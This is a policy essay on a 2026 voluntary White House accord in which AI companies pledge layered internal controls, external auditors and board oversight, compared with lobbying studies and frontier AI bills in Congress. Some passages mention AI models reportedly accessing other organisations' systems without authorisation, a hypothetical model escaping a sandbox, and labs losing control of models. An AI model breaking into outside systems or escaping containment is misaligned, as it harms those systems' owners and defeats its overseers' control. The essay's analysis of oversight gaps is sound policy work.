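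The labels deserve some caution. The researchers told the model not to rely on key phrases, because words such as "risk" and "transparency" appear in submissions with very different aims. Two models agreed on about 85% of the labels, though both can make the same mistake. The instructions counted every trade association as civil society, which put a lobby group for software companies in the same category as a civil rights organisation. That probably makes the gap between industry and civil society look smaller than it was.

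In their submissions, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws, and Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks. Anthropic also described "powerful AI" as having, among other traits, intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, and both companies got part of what they wanted. Under the plan, a federal centre would evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. The plan didn't override state laws, but it said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. Because the plan defined neither word, a state legislator considering a bill like SB 53 could not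 tell whether it would cost the state money, and might drop a bill that a precise rule would have allowed.

### What written comments leave out

Companies lobby out of public view as well as through written submissions. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence makes policy serve the industry at the public's expense. None of the experts was affiliated at the time with a company developing general-purpose models.

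| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The interviewees saw a list of possible channels before answering, which may have inflated the counts. Most worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, and one mentioned limiting regulation to self-regulation. But most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

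Broad promises of responsibility could help companies set the policy agenda by making their conduct look like something for them to manage. Wei and colleagues did not test this. They found that regulatory capture is hard to diagnose because someone must first define the public interest. Their interviewees proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews.

Another theory is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only they can supply. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited considerably more research and law.

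This is some evidence against the theory, but only for public comments. Tran and colleagues counted the sources in each comment and did not measure whether agencies acted on them. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a study of public comments does not cover. The September 2026 agreement came from a meeting between Trump and the companies' leaders.

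### Four layers of controls

Trump released the agreement as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, as did the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI.

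Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Robust internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
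3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Applying the six elements to the first and third layers shows how differently two promises in one short document can work.

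| Element | "Robust internal controls" | An external auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company that signed | Each company that signed |
| Action | Monitor capabilities and alignment | Have an outsider assess the controls |
| Threshold | None, since "robust" has no measure | None for what the auditor must find, but a company either has an auditor or doesn't |
| Evidence | Reports to the board committee | Reports to the board committee |
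| Deadline | None at signing | None at signing |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated |

An outsider could find out fairly easily whether Larch has hired an auditor, but not whether its controls are "robust", and the auditor can't settle that question either. Suppose Larch's controls alert its managers only when a model succeeds in more than 45 of 50 simulated break-ins. The internal team confirms that the alert works, the auditor agrees and the board committee reads both reports. Larch has all four layers in place, yet a model that succeeds in 44 break-ins sets off no alert. In the second and third layers, the internal team and the auditor check whether the controls work as Larch intended, not whether they are strict enough.

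The part about hacking comes closer to a criterion that can be checked, because outsiders can often establish that a model broke into somebody's network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this part to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed, including four in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. But the companies promised controls meant to prevent break-ins, so Larch could argue that a break-in despite robust controls is bad luck rather than a breach.

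The second layer has a similar problem. The agreement asks companies to "empower" an internal team but does not specify whether the team could delay a test or a release. The 2023 White House commitments also left the word undefined. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI already had staff who could see the problem but lacked the power to make executives act on it.

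### "Morally binding"

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The FTC could still treat a false public claim about an audit as deceptive, but it would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't robust.

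The people involved soon described the agreement in different ways. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu takes Sacks to mean that the job was done. Zuckerberg also called the agreement a start, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

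The 2026 case resembles the dispute over Do Not Track, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden disagreement because the signatories probably knew that they disagreed. The Do Not Track dispute was about what the industry had promised, while the signatories in 2026 differed mainly over what should happen next. The agreement leaves that open with the wording "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which both a supporter and an opponent of legislation could sign.

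The agreement's subject also lacks a settled name. Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the agreement uses the term for AI in general. Other people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, and some want to prohibit its development. If Congress adopted that prohibition with the president's terminology, the wording would also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. A court would surely avoid that result, but legislators who use the word in negotiations will need to check what the other side means by it.

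### The case for the agreement

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump argued that frontier models are complex and that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. That is a reason to start with the companies' own controls, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to bring in external auditors.

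A better argument for the board committee is that it creates a record of what directors were told. If an auditor tells Larch's directors in March that its sandbox has a hole, and a model escapes through it in June, Larch can't plausibly say that nobody senior knew. That record could help a regulator or someone suing the company, even though the agreement itself has no penalty. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a computer-access law that doesn't depend on what the company promised. The legal risk could also give a cautious company a reason to keep its auditors' findings vague.

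The agreement also covers companies that disagree sharply about how fast to develop AI. Getting all six to accept outside audits is useful because a company that pays for careful checks is less likely to fear that the others will skip them. But the broad wording may have made this possible, because Musk, Amodei and Huang could each sign a promise of "robust" controls without first agreeing on a test that any of their models might fail.

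Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. The agreement does little about any of these. But Pascal overstates the case, because an auditor who finds a hole in a sandbox reduces some risk even if no law requires the audit.

### Deadlines after signing

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. This is probably the task force whose chairs met the signatories on 3 December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, says the chairs and signatories agreed on official deadlines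 for four of the agreement's central goals. Companies have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors and also accepted deadlines for establishing internal controls.

The agreement therefore became more precise 65 days after the signing. The deadline for auditors is an improvement, because on 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. A company that can't answer will have missed the deadline, or will at least look as if it has. The deadline for internal controls adds less, because if nobody has defined "robust", Larch can meet any date by declaring its existing controls robust.

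Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle when the audit happens or what it covers. An auditor hired on 30 December might not see a model until summer, and might then see only what the company chooses to show. The task force would have to specify what auditors can inspect, what they test it against and who reads the result before anyone could tell whether a company had kept its promise. The standards that the companies agreed to develop together could eventually fill some of these gaps, but the companies would then be audited against standards they wrote themselves.

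The White House agreement is a clear case of a vague promise being tightened after signing, as the ozone convention was, though the process was much faster and settled far less. The vagueness may have helped by getting everyone to sign before arguing about dates, but the signatories had other reasons to look for auditors. The EU's code of practice already calls for outside evaluators, and Illinois had passed its audit law. A company subject to those rules gives up little by promising Trump an auditor too.

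### The bills in Congress

Interest in legislation did not fade that autumn, which suggests that the agreement had not removed the demand for a law. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the publication Transformer describes three major proposals by members of Congress. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed by 4 December.

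| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Contains no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions |

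The proposals would go far beyond the agreement by letting the government decide that a model is too dangerous. Much of the industry had asked in 2025 for federal law to preempt stronger state laws, but the proposals don't do this.

A binding law can still contain undefined terms. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) considers proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements. Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI regulation, asks whether the term covers a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. If it covers both, a pause would stop much of the ordinary work at an AI company, but if it covers neither, a company could hand over most of its research to AI and still comply. A court or regulator could at least decide what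 the term means in a law, which is not the case for "responsible" in a company's pledge.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government define danger. Federal agencies would create a scale of hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and specify the safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences.

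This is nearly the opposite of delegated definition, but the law would still be imprecise at first because Congress would be voting on a scale that didn't exist yet. The framework gives the agencies six months to publish it, which looks optimistic given Anthropic's difficulty in defining its own thresholds and the delays to Europe's technical standards. If the agencies ran late, companies would probably keep using their own definitions, as the advertising industry did with consent.

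### Whether the agreement displaced a law

The best evidence that the agreement is displacing legislation is how the administration presented it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball calls the agreement a stopgap in place of federal legislation. Members of Congress who oppose the bills can now point to a document in which six companies voluntarily accept audits.

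But the president opposed new AI legislation anyway, and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI, and called consensus "elusive". A president who prefers self-regulation is likely both to seek a voluntary agreement and to resist a bill. So the agreement and the lack of a law could have the same cause, in which case Congress would have passed nothing even if the companies had refused to sign.

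Under Maxwell and colleagues' model, the agreement looks slightly odd as a way to stop a federal law. In their worked example, companies need not act if a campaign for a law has at most a 30% chance of success. The president opposed legislation, so the chance of a strict federal law in September 2026 was probably low. The companies may have wanted to reassure customers or please the president. They may also have been planning for what would follow the midterm elections, which were five weeks away. Lorica thought Democratic gains could win the proposals a more serious hearing.

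Anthropic's later actions also count against simple displacement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily in the meantime. One is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is far more precise than "robust internal controls", though outsiders would need access to Anthropic's records to check it. Amodei already wanted to slow frontier development before the agreement, so the essay shows only that signing did not end one company's support for a law, and other companies may differ.

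Microsoft, which did not sign, went further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, and it wants a discussion about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. In 2023, Microsoft asked the EU to drop a requirement to involve independent experts, partly because the company had already promised to arrange outside audits. It now sees a role for mandatory government tests alongside company evaluations and independent assessments. Microsoft cites a series of incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and these are the most likely reason for the change.

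Microsoft's proposal is closest to the MONITOR Act, but a law can require testing without requiring approval. Suppose the government tests a Larch model and finds that it can break into 44 of 50 simulated networks. Larch might be free to release the model after the test unless the law also requires approval, in which case an official could refuse. A company can therefore call for "mandatory testing" and later oppose the bill that would let officials act on the results, much as Google and Microsoft supported European regulation in general while resisting particular clauses.

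Displacement could still happen in 2027. The clearest sign would be a legislator withdrawing support for one of the three proposals and citing the companies' audits, especially if the audits had found little because nobody had told the auditors what to look for. Conversion is also possible, since the agreement suggests turning its four layers into law. If Congress enacted them word for word, a company would have a legal duty to maintain robust controls and to check that they worked "as intended". Unless the statute also let a regulator define "robust", the company's intentions would still set the standard.
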